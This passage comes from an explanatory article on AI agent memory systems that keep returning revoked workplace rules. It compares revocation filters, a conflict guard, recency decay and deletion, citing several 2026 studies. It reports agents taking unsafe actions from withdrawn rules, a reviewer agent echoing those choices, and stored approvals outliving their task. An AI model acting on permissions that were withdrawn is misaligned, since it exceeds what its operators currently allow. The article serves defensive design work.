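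Telling the agent to disregard outdated facts did little, because the agent couldn't tell which ones were outdated. The check on the chosen action worked better, but it received the text of the revoked rules, which a real application normally wouldn't have. Excluding revoked records from the search solved the problem completely. With mem0, that setting changed the outcome in 39 of the 81 combinations of scenario and model, always in the same direction.

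An alternative is to show the agent both the withdrawn rule and the current one, labeled as such. In *When Old Facts Return* (Yadav, 2026), a small model answered 95.4% of questions correctly when the prompt contained only current facts. Accuracy fell to 84.6% when the prompt also stated what each value used to be.

*When Retrieval Is Not Enough* (Poikarayil, Babu and colleagues, 2026) reports a larger effect. The researchers gave two models four numbered statements and told them that higher numbers were newer. Both models answered all 74 questions correctly when given the correct statement and three unrelated ones. When the researchers replaced one unrelated statement with an outdated version of the answer, accuracy fell to 44.6% for Qwen2.5-7B and 87.8% for Qwen3-14B. These are small models, and many of the "newer" facts contradicted common knowledge, such as a false author for *The Marriage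 of Figaro*. A stronger model might make few such mistakes with a workplace rule, but an agent gains nothing from seeing the old rule if the question concerns only the present.

### Where the guard fails

The filter works only when revoked records are marked. Shen and colleagues built a guard that is meant to work without such marks, as a layer between the agent and any memory system. It first removes any records marked as revoked. Then it looks for pairs of records that share many words but contain opposite terms, different quantities or a different number of negations, and removes the older record of each pair.

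The second step works only if the guard can determine which record is older. An early version inferred age from the order of the search results. On a system that exposed no dates, it removed the new rule and kept the old one, and the rate of unsafe actions rose from 0% to 100%. The final version keeps both records when it can't date them, and reports the conflict.

When the memory systems had to detect the change themselves, the guard's results were mixed. With mem0, it eliminated the few remaining unsafe actions. With Zep, it reduced them only from 364 to 315 out of 810, because Zep had split single rules into several records and revoked only some of them. It caught 4 of Zep's 14 revoked records. It slightly increased unsafe actions with cognee, from 44 to 53, and with Graphiti, from 81 to 83. Across all the systems in this version of the test, it wrongly withheld 22 of 132 current records,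 or one in six. Comparing words is therefore a poor substitute for recording the revocation properly.

### Decisions that outlive the rule

An agent may also save notes on its decisions. If it approves a website update under the old rule and writes "approved after one review" to memory, the note is a new, current record, so a filter that removes the old rule would not normally remove the note.

Shen and colleagues tested this on Graphiti. When they stored each unsafe decision as an explicit record, later agents took the unsafe action in 72 to 83% of runs, even with the filter on. When they instead passed the decision through Graphiti's ordinary process for new text, the system kept only 22 of 358 notes as current records, and agents took the unsafe action in 8 to 13% of runs. An application that logs its agents' decisions is closer to the first case. It could record which rule each decision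 relied on, so that withdrawing a rule also marks the decisions based on it, much as revoking a delegation can end the grants that descend from it.

Asking a second agent to review the decision didn't help much. The reviewer received its own question and never saw the first agent's proposal, but it searched the same memory. When the first agent chose the unsafe action, the reviewer did too in 96% of runs, or 82% if the first agent had saved no note. Both agents also used the same model in each run, which makes agreement more likely. With the filter on every search, neither agent chose the unsafe action. If an operator filtered only the first agent's searches, the reviewer could still retrieve withdrawn rules.

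The filter also reduced harm when agents had tools. They used a dangerous tool in 62 of 360 runs without the filter and in 8 with it. Blocking dangerous commands at the tool itself left the figure at 62, because the block didn't classify most of the agents' actions as dangerous.

### Why age is a poor guide

Memory systems can also rank facts by age, so that old ones gradually drop out of the results. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) gives a typical formula:

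$$\text{score}(m) = \alpha \cdot \text{similarity}(q, m) + (1 - \alpha)\, e^{-\lambda\, \Delta t}$$

Here Δ*t* is the time since an agent last used the fact, λ sets how fast it fades, and α sets how much similarity counts. The argument for fading is that preferences change, and when two facts conflict, the newer one is usually right. Fading also needs no marks, which is attractive because systems often fail to record them.

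But rules don't expire at a steady rate. Suppose the clinic has a three-year-old rule against emailing test results, and no agent has used it since. With a 30-day half-life and equal weights, the rule scores 0.45 on a question it matches closely (a similarity of 0.9). Yesterday's message about somebody's new email address, with a similarity of only 0.3, scores 0.64. The rule is still in force, but the agent may never see it. If the clinic introduced the one-reviewer rule last month and withdrew it this morning, the formula still counts that rule as recent. Each use resets the clock, as with an idle limit, so a withdrawn rule keeps a high recency score as long as agents consult it every day.

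In *Not All Memories Age the Same*, Karhade (2026) measured how much search quality can suffer when all memories fade at the same rate. On simulated records covering five years, a standard measure of search quality fell from 0.274 without fading to 0.015 with a single rate. Separate rates for different kinds of fact raised it to 0.260, which was still no better than ignoring age. In real Wikipedia articles, the typical opening sentence lasted 43 days and the typical category label about 20 years. Among facts of the same kind, those that had lasted longer were generally less likely to be replaced soon, so a long-standing rule may be safer to rely on than a new one.

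Even the order of statements can mislead. Yadav took 130 changes from software projects and stored the old value of each, then the new one. In a second test, the system read the old statement again afterwards, as an agent might by opening an outdated handbook. These are the shares of questions that a small model answered correctly:

| How the system chose what to return | After the change | After rereading the old statement |
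|---|---|---|
| Similarity only | 61.5% | 53.1% |
| Similar facts, newest first | 50.8% | 6.9% |
| Latest value for each subject | 98.5% | 10.8% |
| Latest value, but retired values can't return | – | 97.7% |

The last method works only if no one legitimately restores an old value. If the clinic tries a two-reviewer rule and then returns to one, the system receives "one, two, one", the same sequence as if an agent had reread the handbook. Yadav proves that no method based only on the values and their order can get both cases right. The system must also determine whether the last statement came from someone with the authority to change the rule.

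### When to delete

Deletion is the surest way to stop a memory system from returning an old rule. When langmem and cognee deleted the old rules in Shen and colleagues' test, there was nothing left to filter. But the clinic then loses its audit trail, and a mistaken deletion is hard to undo. If a model mistakes a one-day exception for a permanent change and only marks the usual rule as withdrawn, someone can remove the mark the next morning. If it deletes the rule, someone has to notice that the rule is missing and enter it again. After a deletion, the system also can't recognise the old rule when an agent rereads the handbook.

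Marking personal data invalid is not enough when, for example, a patient asks the clinic to forget a phone number. In *A Graph-Native Bitemporal Memory Store for Conversational AI Agents* (2026), even the delete command only closes a record's date ranges and physically removes nothing. Keeping the record is useful to an auditor but doesn't meet the patient's request.

In *LEDGER*, Islam, Shuvo and colleagues (2026) therefore handle changed facts and deletion requests separately. When a fact changes, their system closes the old version and uses it only for questions about the past. When a user asks it to forget something, the system erases every version and leaves a marker that records the deletion but not the deleted value. Fixed rules, rather than a language model, determine which version is current. User statements and tool results can replace any stored fact, documents can't replace facts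 from those two sources, and an agent's own guesses can't change a stored fact. These rules would stop the old handbook from restoring the one-reviewer rule, but they would also stop a new handbook from replacing what a manager told the system last year.

In tests on conversations the researchers generated, the model never received a deleted value when a user's request only described the fact to forget. Deletion doesn't remove the fact from earlier backups, saved answers or activity logs, which the operator has to clear separately. It can also miss a message if the system never extracted the fact from it.

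### Changes that nobody announces

A system can mark or delete an outdated fact only after detecting that it no longer holds. *STALE* (Chao, Bai and colleagues, 2026) tested changes that a user implies but never states. In one example, a user who cycles to work mentions a broken leg and then asks for help with the commute. The best of the models and memory systems tested, all from before mid-2026, handled 55.2% of such cases correctly. Models often found the newer information but didn't act on it.

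Permissions can go stale in the same way. *When Consent Outlives Context* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, September 2026), a study of production coding agents, found that stored user approvals can outlive the task that prompted them, which raises risk.

A review date would help with rules that nobody withdrew when the reason for them disappeared. If the clinic outsources its website, nobody may think to revoke the rule about reviewers, but a yearly reminder would prompt a manager to review it. Unlike a fading score, the reminder would leave the rule at full strength until the manager decides whether to keep it.
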